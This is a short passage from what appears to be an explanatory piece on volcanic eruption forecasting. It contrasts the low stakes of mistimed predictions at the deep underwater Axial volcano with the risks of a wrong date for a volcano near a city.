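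The harm a wrong date could do also matters. Axial lies about 1,500 metres under water, far from any town, so its scientists can miss a date every year with little consequence. A wrong date for a volcano above a city could cause a needless evacuation or persuade people to stay when they should leave.
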